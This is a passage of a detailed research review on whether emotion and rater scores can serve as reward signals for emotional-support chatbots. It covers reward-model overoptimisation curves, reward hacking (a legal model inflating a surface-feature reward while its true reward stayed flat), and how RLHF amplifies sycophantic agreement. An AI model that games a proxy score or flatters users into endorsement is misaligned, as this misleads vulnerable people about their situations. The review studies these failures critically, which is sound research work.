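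Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal effect "model insufficiency". A straight line fits well where the squared term is small, but selection then moves the replies to where it is large. With a bigger sample of the same kind of replies, the researchers might see that the benefit was levelling off, but they would need replies with more reassurance than the chatbot currently gives to learn whether it later falls.

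### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how real training follows such a curve. They were studying overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy score still goes with better results. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a chatbot against each small model while tracking the gold score.

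They used KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to measure how far the chatbot had moved from its original behaviour. To calculate it, one divides each reply's probability under the trained chatbot by its probability under the original, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the trained chatbot's replies. If the original endorses the user's account in 10% of replies and the trained version does so in 50%, with no other change, the KL distance is about 0.51. For best-of-n sampling, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100.

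With d as the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β the later losses. The reassurance example has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with α = 1 and β = 1/4. The gold score in that formula peaks halfway to the point where the gain has fallen to zero, compared with about 37% of the way there in the formula for reinforcement learning.

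Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more labelled pairs reduced overoptimisation. A penalty on KL distance, a common safeguard, did not improve the gold score at any given distance and worked much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal effects, since normal noise alone could not have caused it.

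Because the experiment used a model in place of people, its curves do not capture any gap between the replies people choose and the replies that help them, which is important in emotional support. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work has extended the result to other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model. DPO, which Kim and colleagues used for their chatbots, is one of these methods, so using it does not avoid the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is closer to how emotion scores are used now, because its reward came from a language model acting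 as judge. When the training judge did not reason before scoring, its scores kept rising while a gold-standard judge's scores started to fall.

Sometimes the true result never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. That reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, and in the second half of training it averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a score for warm phrasing could use many more sympathetic phrases without any change in how people fare.

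Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely train with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M, where K is the permitted KL distance and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The permitted distance should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well. If taken at face value, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues did not test the formula with human preferences or by training chatbots. It also gives no limit for a simulated user like SAGE, whose score does not come from a set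 of comparisons.

Even a strict limit on KL distance may not be enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty works when the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward while doing almost no more good than the original, because making a rare reply much more common adds little KL distance. If a reply's frequency goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL distance is only about 0.08. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes limiting the chi-squared divergence instead, which would be about 100 for the same change.

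### When the chatbot cannot see what a user wants

So far, we have assumed that every user has the same benefit curve, but people want different things from a conversation. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, some characters want agreement and others want a critical analysis, and the chatbot is not told which a character wants. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but that the learner cannot observe. The learner therefore has to combine everyone's feedback into one value for each reply, and how it does so depends on the kind of feedback.

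Imagine ten people who describe similar quarrels. Seven want to hear that they are right, and three want help deciding what to do. Their moods change as follows:

| Reply | The seven | The three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | +5 | −10 | +0.5 |
| A question about what happened | +3 | +10 | +5.1 |

If the developer trains on mood scores, the chatbot learns to ask the question, because the question has the higher average score. If the developer instead has each person choose between the replies, reassurance wins by seven votes to three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats another. The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help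 low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which seriously harms the few users who need them.

This is a real argument for emotion scores, since votes cannot show that a reply upset three people badly. But it relies on a ten-point drop meaning the same thing for different people. Choosing the reply with the highest average also means that everyone gets the same reply. If the three had gained only 4 points from the question and lost nothing from reassurance, reassurance would have had the higher average, and they would have received it too.

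Choices and scores lead to the same ranking when hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every reply. When the kind of noise differs between replies, a reward model can predict a range of values for each reply, and the developer can avoid replies that some people would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 13% of cases, down from 25%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

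A counselling chatbot can also find out what someone wants by asking. But a chatbot that learns to tell users apart might endorse only those who reward it. Researchers have tested this possibility with hidden users who seek emotional validation.

### The mean reward gap

A developer can partly predict, before training, whether a reward will make a chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider messages in which a user expresses a false belief. The mean reward gap is the average reward for the original chatbot's replies that agree with the belief, minus the average for its replies that correct it. Under weak training pressure, agreement becomes more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative.

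Suppose a chatbot agrees 40% of the time and every agreeing reply earns half a point more than every correcting one. Training raises the agreement rate by roughly the training pressure times 0.4 × 0.6 times the half-point gap. At a pressure of 0.2, agreement rises from 40% to 42.4%. With pressure 25 times as strong, the exact formula gives 89%, so a slight preference in the reward can make the chatbot agree almost every time.

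Strong pressure also favours the types of reply that earn the highest rewards, even if their average reward is lower. If replies that agree with the user average 60 and replies that correct the user average 62, but a few agreeing replies reach 95, weak pressure makes the chatbot agree less often and strong pressure makes it agree more often.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Optimising for these scores with best-of-n sampling made sycophantic agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

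The researchers also conjecture that rewards are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the message rates the replies. With a simulated user, the same model also writes the story and scores the response, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture in that setting.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. They prove that this changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, measured by KL distance. In counselling, such a penalty might not reduce comfort much, since Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation between comfort and endorsement. Knowing when to apply it would be harder, because a developer can look up the answer to a factual question but not whether a user's sister has never cared. A penalty on all endorsement would sometimes withhold support from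 people who are right.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Training on an imperfect score is safe if the score and the benefit rise together over the whole range that training can reach. Random error need not prevent this if it is light-tailed and unrelated to the benefit. A score can also be safe in one respect but not in another. For example, training on a score that favours gentle correction over endorsement will reduce sycophancy even if the score is poor at identifying who is recovering.

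Limited optimisation often helps even when a score eventually misleads. If the chatbot in the reassurance example starts at x = 1, users are better off as long as training stops before x = 3. If its replies are spread evenly between 0 and 2, choosing the best of 100 gives an average x of 1.98, just below the peak. Selection cannot overshoot here because no reply goes past 2. If some did, selection would favour them, and Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling does eventually fall. Reinforcement learning could overshoot even from this starting point, because it changes which replies the chatbot writes.

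Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a much more general setting. They prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable system pursuing a fixed proxy for good outcomes will cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers can typically correct the objective. A counselling chatbot is far from this extreme case, so the result about limiting capabilities is more relevant to it than the warning about catastrophe.

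Developers can extend the safe range by updating the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh human feedback, adds βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, and the extra feedback does not recover the gold score lost to noise. For an emotion score, fresh feedback would mean finding out how real people fared after talking to the newly trained chatbot.

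A developer cannot tell from the score alone when to stop raising it, because it keeps rising after the benefit has peaked. Wang and colleagues achieved a large rise in simulated users' mood, but the benefit may still be growing, may have levelled off or may already be falling.

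## Whether automated raters agree with clinicians and lay people

Developers cannot tell from an emotion score alone when it has stopped tracking benefit, so they need an outside check. The usual one is to have people rate the same replies and compare their ratings with the automated rater's. This is much cheaper than following users for months, and a score that most counsellors would dispute makes a poor training target. The level of agreement depends largely on what is being rated. Language models match clinicians fairly well on whether a reply contains a particular behaviour, such as asking the person to say more, but they can give a higher score for overall session quality to the counsellor that experts consider worse.

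### How to read an agreement figure

Two raters will often agree by chance. Suppose two counsellors each find endorsement in 20 of 100 replies and agree on 84 of the 100. If each had picked 20 replies at random, they would have agreed on about 68, both saying no to 64 and yes to 4. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. If each counsellor had found endorsement in half the replies, the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that treats a disagreement of two points as four times as serious as a disagreement of one.

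The intraclass correlation (ICC) does a similar job for numerical ratings, but its two versions, consistency and absolute agreement, can give very different values. Suppose a clinician gives four chatbots average empathy scores of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and a language model gives them 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The consistency ICC is 1 because the order and gaps match, but the absolute agreement ICC is only 0.45 because each of the model's scores is one point higher than the clinician's.

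An ordinary correlation would also be 1 in this example, and many studies report only this correlation. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between model judges and experts across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a correlation of only 0.48 when it rated counselling replies on five aspects of safety.

### The right order with inflated marks

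*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by four language models with those of three people with psychiatric training. Both groups rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, nine from chatbots and one from a human, on seven qualities from 1 to 5. On empathy, the models ranked the nine chatbots much as the experts did, with consistency between 0.84 and 0.91. Absolute agreement was only 0.29 to 0.50, because the models' empathy scores were 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on average. The consistency estimates are uncertain because the study compared only nine chatbots. For one judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval for consistency ran from 0.43 to 0.96.

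Uniform inflation would not harm training, because GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each reward, so an extra 0.8 on every reply cancels out. But training depends on ranking replies to the same message correctly, and these consistency figures compare averages over 1,000 messages, which smooth out most errors. On individual replies, the empathy scores of models and experts still typically differed by almost 0.9 of a point after correction for the general inflation. Some of that difference must come from inconsistency among the experts.

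Agreement on safety was among the worst, with consistency as low as 0.26. However, the experts gave all nine chatbots average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, so any rater would have had little difference to detect. A fairer test would include chatbots that clinicians consider unsafe.

### Questions about visible behaviour

Kumar and colleagues, who found that nine questions about empathy mostly recorded a single impression, also compared different kinds of question. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models applied four questionnaires, with 21 questions in all, to 200 conversations. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and that median. The results varied widely by question:

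| Question about the supporter's messages | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd workers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they encourage the person to elaborate? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Do they give practical support, such as advice? | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Do they show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Do they dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

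The experts agreed less about understanding, which is harder to point to in the text than a question or a piece of advice. Dismissal is a worrying exception to Gemini's generally good results, because it is a specific behaviour that a developer would badly want to catch. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it turned the person's trouble into something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others read it as emotional validation, encouragement to elaborate or a sign of understanding.

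On six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. The crowd workers agreed with these recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts. The researchers suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have been too generous, in which case their ratings would match without any shared insight. Even so, an automated rater that copied these experts perfectly would have been a poor guide to how understood the recipients felt.

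Better questions can raise agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, narrowed its questions and arranged them in a structured flow. Chance-corrected agreement among clinicians who had practised with the test was 0.77, and model judges agreed with clinicians at least as well. In *MindEval* (2025), whose criteria come from guidelines for supervising psychologists, the judge's agreement with psychologists was also within the range of the psychologists' agreement with each other, which is a demanding standard only if they agree closely.

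### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

Chi and colleagues used narrow questions to measure endorsement, the behaviour that is easiest to miss in a warm reply. Working with a clinical psychologist, they defined nine things a reply can do. For each one, a rater first decides whether the reply does it and, if so, how strongly, from 1 to 4. One is stating other people's motives, or how things will turn out, as fact. "They clearly don't respect you" scores 3. Another is agreeing about blame, and its example of a 4 includes "You deserve better than people like that," which is very close to what the reassuring chatbot told the woman about her sister.

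GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, replied three times to each of 2,991 Reddit posts from forums for venting or for asking advice. It wrote one reply with no special instruction, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the replies. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds measures that rise and fall together, and the nine behaviours fell into three groups:

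- Soothe combines emotional validation, calming the person down and affirming their worth.
- Reframe combines offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology and disagreeing with the person about blame.
- Endorse combines agreeing with the person's explanation of events, agreeing about blame and raising the emotional temperature.

Soothe and Reframe tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.31, while Endorse was almost unrelated to either. Each Soothe behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, and each Endorse behaviour in 19% to 40%. The two instructions had these effects, in standard deviations, compared with no instruction:

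| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The changes in Endorse are modest, but reply length partly concealed them. After adjustment for length, the gap between friend and therapist on Endorse grew to 0.43 standard deviations, and the gap on Soothe was no longer reliable. The friend-style replies agreed more often with the person's explanation (by 13 percentage points) and with their view of who was to blame (by 7 points), but they were no more heated. They often expressed this agreement in a measured tone, which a sentiment score would probably not detect as agreement.

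To test the two judges, Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme code 60 of the replies independently. In a separate study, 94 American adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies, without being told that a machine had written them, and filled in a simplified version of the form. About three of them rated each reply. The weighted kappas were:

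| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On Endorse, the models appear to agree with the experts better than the experts agree with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against that reading, because averaging two people's ratings cancels some of their individual quirks. If two experts agree at 0.40, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate at only about 0.76 with their average. The models did well against that limit, but the two experts only partly shared the standard the models were matching. The estimate of the experts' agreement is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

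Two features of the test probably make the judges look better than they are. First, the researchers chose replies that covered the whole range of Qwen's own Endorse scores, and raters agree more easily on such a sample than on ordinary replies, most of which endorse little. Second, agreement can't reveal a flaw in the rating form. "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal" scores 1 for emotional validation because it refers to the person's feelings, while a reply that never mentions feelings scores 0. Two raters could follow that rule perfectly and both score the dismissive reply higher.

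The lay raters had much more trouble recognising endorsement than soothing. Individually, their ICC was 0.29 for Soothe but only 0.08 for Endorse, which is barely better than chance. By majority vote on each reply, they caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, or 60%, compared with 86% for Soothe. With so few instances, the true figure for endorsement could be between 42% and 75%. Both experts agreed on these 30 instances, so lay people may miss even more of the subtle ones. They seldom saw endorsement where both experts saw none, which suggests that they overlooked it rather than guessed.

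The raters also found the two styles about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend-style replies 2.87 and the therapist-style replies 2.78, scores that were equivalent under the researchers' planned test. They could tell the styles apart to some extent, identifying the role behind a reply 48% of the time, against 33% expected from guessing. Training on equal ratings would neither push a chatbot towards endorsement nor discourage it.

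These people were reading about strangers' troubles, and someone in the middle of their own quarrel might react differently. The study covered only the first reply to each post and did not measure how anyone felt or what happened to them afterwards. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes deserved, because some people really have been treated unfairly. A developer can therefore use the judges to measure how often a chatbot endorses its users' accounts, but not to decide how often it should.

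### Whole counselling sessions

Experts find it harder to agree about a whole session. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts rate 18 Japanese-language sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Four of the five scales came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people voice their own reasons for change, and the fifth measured overall quality. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.03 on the scale for how the counsellor responds when a client argues against changing, and 0.20 to 0.26 on the other four.

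Averaging ratings across experts makes them much more reliable. For the four better scales, the researchers estimate a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84 when the ratings of all 15 experts are averaged. A typical session had only nine raters, and the standard formula gives roughly 0.69 to 0.76 for that number. The experts had not practised together on the scales, and training might have brought their ratings closer. Still, a developer who validates an automated judge against one clinician's ratings of each session may be comparing it mostly with noise.

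Four recent models scored every session three times. All four rated overall quality above the expert panel's average, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the panel across the five scales. Its scores were 0.02 points away from the panel's average on partnership (how far the counsellor works with the client as an equal) but 1.17 points above it on overall quality.

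The overall score also changed which counsellor looked better. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in two sets of six sessions. One version had only a minimal instruction, and the other had a structured procedure that required two reflections of the client's statements before each question.

| Rater | Partnership: minimal | Partnership: structured | Overall: minimal | Overall: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
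| Expert panel | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured version on both partnership and overall quality. All four models also rated it higher on partnership, but on overall quality GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the minimal version about half a point higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two almost equally. Six sessions per version is a small sample, but in this comparison a reward based on GPT-5.5's overall score would have favoured the version that experts thought worse, while one based on its partnership score would have favoured the version they preferred.

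The models' written reasons suggest why they overrated the sessions. They often gave credit for a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick progress to a plan, even when the session had little emotional depth. The experts complained about shallow reflection of feelings and too much direction. Repeating the scoring would not necessarily have exposed the problem, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 across the models for overall quality, and every model still scored too high.

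Asking a narrow question does not guarantee an accurate rating either. The models also rated counsellors' handling of arguments against change 0.9 to 1.5 points too high. The sessions may partly explain this error, because the simulated clients resisted so little that the counsellors had few chances to show the skill.

### Simulated clients who are easy to help

The experts in the Japanese study rated the clients' naturalness 4.65 out of 10 on average and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) heard similar complaints in Singapore in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*. Twelve trained volunteers each chatted with a distressed client played by GPT-4o, and six mental health professionals then reviewed two recordings each. The professionals found the client's worries about school and friendship familiar. But one called the client "too perfect", and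 another found it "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. They expected a real client to hesitate, dwell on feelings or resist suggestions, rather than cheer up within 11 minutes.

The volunteers gave a median rating for realism of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5 from the professionals. The two groups agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the conversation felt natural (a kappa of −0.24). Only one professional judged each session, so some of these differences may be individual taste. One professional thought that a volunteer had mistaken the client's agreement for real progress, when the client might only have been trying to please. An emotion score that rises when a simulated user agrees could overstate progress in the same way.

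In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) tried to simulate less obliging users. They trained a simulator on 8,868 Reddit conversations to play people who differ in how much they resist advice, how much they reveal and how much they write. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred its users to those of three existing simulators in about 70% of comparisons, although the simulator only partly kept to the profile it was given.

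The researchers then tested seven chatbots. All scored well on support skills and differed little with cooperative users, but their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed with the more varied users. Weaker chatbots apologised repeatedly when users resisted and kept probing in the same way when users said little. Zhang and colleagues' ranking barely changed when other models played SAGE's users, but Heo and colleagues' result suggests that how the users behave may matter more than which model plays them.

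GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations, and it might have marked chatbots down simply because the users sounded unhappy. To check, Heo and colleagues had two graduate students in clinical psychology rate 60 of the conversations. The students' ratings were also lower with the varied users, and GPT-4o-mini understated the drop on four of the five support skills. For suggestions, the students' ratings fell by 1.58 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.07. The rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the students' was 0.74 for suggestions but only 0.38 for comforting, the skill closest to what most emotion scores are meant to measure.

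### SAGE's correlation with a relationship questionnaire

SAGE's correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory is based on a 12-statement version of the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 filled it in from the inner thoughts it had written for the simulated users while working out how each reply changed their scores. Those thoughts are in effect the model's reasons for the scores, so the questionnaire results could hardly have differed much from them. The test was still worth running because a low correlation would have revealed that the simulation was incoherent, but the high correlation is little evidence of how people would feel.

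Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how naturally the conversations flowed, how attentive the chatbot was and how deep the connection seemed. This is somewhat better evidence because the rater judged the dialogue rather than the simulated user's private thoughts. But the rater was again DeepSeek-V3, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had devised the three criteria. If language models tend to rate the same kind of supportive talk highly, both correlations will be high whether or not people would rate it highly too.

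The check with human annotators does not have this problem. They agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time about whether a user's mood should rise or fall, but with each other only 78.5% of the time, so SAGE was at least as close to a typical annotator as another annotator was. How far this agreement exceeds chance depends on how often moods rose. If rises and falls were equally common, 85.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.71, but if four in five changes were rises, it would be about 0.54. The annotators also judged only the direction of each change, while its size matters in training too. A chatbot could therefore learn from a simulated user that is usually right about whether a reply helps but wrong about which replies help most.

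## Whether emotion scores follow symptoms in therapy and chat records

Agreement between raters shows only that different people read a conversation the same way. Many therapy services also ask clients to fill in symptom questionnaires throughout treatment, and researchers have compared the answers with automated scores of the language used in sessions. Clients who sound more negative tend to report more symptoms. But when researchers follow one client over time, the score changes only slightly with the symptoms. This matters for training because a chatbot trained on an emotion score is rewarded for changing one person's score.

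### Words and feelings in everyday life

An emotion score can follow symptoms only if people's words reflect how they feel. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) asked 934 young adults in the United States to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings in short phone recordings and to rate their emotions at the same time. Models trained on 12,285 of these recordings predicted the ratings of people who were not in the training data. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal (how activated a person feels) and 0.24 for sadness. Predictions from LIWC's word counts were nearly as accurate as those from a modern language model's representation of the text, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36 for contentment.

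The instruction to talk about feelings probably helped the models' predictions, though users of a support chatbot also talk about their feelings. When the researchers removed words such as "happy" and "angry", the predictions became only a little less accurate, so the models had learned from more than explicit emotion words. The weak result for sadness is discouraging for emotional support. Koch and colleagues suggest that participants reported too little sadness for the models to learn from, and that people may express sadness by staying silent.

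A smaller phone study, *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022), similarly found that people used more positive-emotion words, fewer negative-emotion words and more "we" when they felt better. The match between language and feeling looks weaker on social media, because the outsiders and language models that Li and colleagues tested often disagreed with writers about their emotions.

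Negative language may also be a better sign that someone is unwell than positive language is that someone is well. *The words of our inner worlds* (2026) examined how people describe their wandering thoughts. People with more anxiety, depression and negative feeling used more negative-emotion words. Those with higher wellbeing used more positive language, but this link was weaker and disappeared in some checks.

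### Therapy sessions and questionnaires

In *Decoding emotions*, Eberhardt, Schaffrath and colleagues (2024) analysed 85 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 35 patients at a university clinic in Trier, Germany. A classifier trained on tweets estimated how likely each of the patient's sentences was to be positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the estimates over each session. After each session, patients rated how sad, ashamed, anxious, angry, content, energetic and relaxed they had felt.

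Across sessions with the same patient, positive language correlated at 0.35 with positive feelings, and negative language correlated at 0.35 with negative feelings. The therapists also rated their patients' feelings, and their ratings correlated with the patients' own at 0.36 for positive feelings and 0.47 for negative ones. Using only a transcript, the classifier did about as well as the therapists on positive feelings.

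Feelings during a session are not the same as symptoms. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, used the OQ-45, a 45-question form about symptoms, relationships and roles such as work. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. The researchers collected 751 online sessions with 94 clients at a low-fee clinic in California, where most of the therapists were students. A classifier rated each utterance from −2 to 2, and the session's score was the average of these ratings, weighted by speaking time.

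The clients' scores correlated at −0.31 with their total distress, so clients who spoke more positively tended to be less distressed. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 10% of their variance, so about 90% of the variation in distress is unrelated to the score. If both measures follow bell curves, someone who picks two sessions at random and guesses that the more negative-sounding one came with more distress will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

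The correlation was slightly stronger for symptoms (−0.34) and weaker for relationships (−0.20) and social roles (−0.19). A score like this would therefore be least informative about problems like the woman's quarrel with her sister.

Clients filled in the questionnaire before each session, so the correlation cannot show whether a session helped. Their therapists also had to read the results before the session. They may have discussed a bad result with the client, which would have made the client's language more negative and strengthened the correlation.

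In a sample transcript from the study, a client says that pausing to observe feelings has helped and that "naturally there is less overwhelm". The classifier rated this as negative, presumably because of the word "overwhelm". Averaging over a session removes many such errors, but people often describe progress by naming the problem that has shrunk, so some of the errors may consistently make the scores of improving clients more negative.

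### Comparing people and following one person

A mood score can help identify which clients are most unwell without showing whether any of them is improving. For example, a program might score two clients' language for mood from 0 to 100. One client scores 60 in both March and May, while her symptoms fall from 8 points to 4. The other scores 40 both times, while his symptoms fall from 20 to 10. In each month, the client with the higher mood score has fewer symptoms, but neither client's score changes as their symptoms halve.

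The correlation of −0.31 mixes these two comparisons because Faust and colleagues pooled between 2 and 32 sessions from each client. The correlation was −0.32 among clients with five or fewer sessions, so a few clients with many sessions do not explain the overall result. This check does not separate the two comparisons.

*The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026) studied 6,229 clients of Talkspace, a company that offers therapy by text message and employs one of the researchers. Clients completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety about every three weeks. The researchers scored the messages from each three-week period with 13 automated raters and compared the average scores with the symptoms clients reported next. They first explored the data from 3,729 clients, then publicly registered their plan and repeated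 the analysis on the other 2,500.

The table gives results for five of the raters in the second group. Each number is a standardised coefficient, and a negative number means that more positive language went with fewer symptoms.

| Automated rater | Client's language: comparing clients | Client's language: same client over time | Therapist's language: same client over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, a word list | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
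| LIWC, a word list | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| DistilBERT, a trained classifier | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Naive Bayes, a trained classifier | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1, a language model | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Across all 13 raters and both groups, the coefficients ranged from −0.18 to −0.40 for comparisons between clients and from about zero to −0.09 for the same client over time. Symptom totals had a standard deviation of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 45, so even at −0.09, a typical change in the emotion score corresponds to a difference of at most about one symptom point.

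The scores also missed much of the clients' improvement. Over about nine weeks, the average symptom total fell from 22.2 to 15.2. Most raters' scores for the clients' language became slightly more positive over the same period, but Llama's did not change and Naive Bayes's became more negative. Clients reported that they were better, but the study had no untreated group, so it can't show that therapy caused the improvement.

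Some of this weakness may come from the method. Averaging over three weeks can hide shorter changes, and the Llama model was small and could only label each text positive or negative. A newer model with a finer scale might do better. However, the study included only clients who had completed at least three questionnaires over six weeks or more, so it cannot show how well the scores would identify people who leave early.

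Comparing different clients can give the opposite result from following one client over time. Vartiainen and colleagues also measured how much more positive each therapist's reply was than the client's preceding message. Clients with more symptoms tended to have a larger gap, perhaps because their messages were more negative. For the same client over time, however, a larger gap went with slightly fewer symptoms when messages were scored by LIWC and several other raters (−0.04 for LIWC in the second group), but with slightly more when they were scored by VADER (0.05). The choice of rater could therefore change a developer's conclusion about how upbeat a chatbot should be.

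### Detecting more kinds of emotion

A single scale from negative to positive may be too crude to track symptoms. In *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recognise 28 categories of emotion, using 54,000 labelled Reddit comments translated into German. They applied it to 553 sessions with 124 patients at the Trier clinic. Together, the 28 scores predicted the symptoms patients reported before each session, with a correlation of 0.50 (25% of the variance). An earlier analysis they cite reached only 0.08 using negative sentiment alone.

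Negative emotions contributed almost twice as much to these predictions as the positive emotions that went with fewer symptoms. But some positive categories, such as desire, went with more symptoms. Desire often meant that a patient lacked something, such as sleep or an accepting partner. Koch and colleagues similarly found that people who used words like "hope" and "wish" were less content. "I want my sister back" might therefore count as positive emotion even though it expresses a loss.

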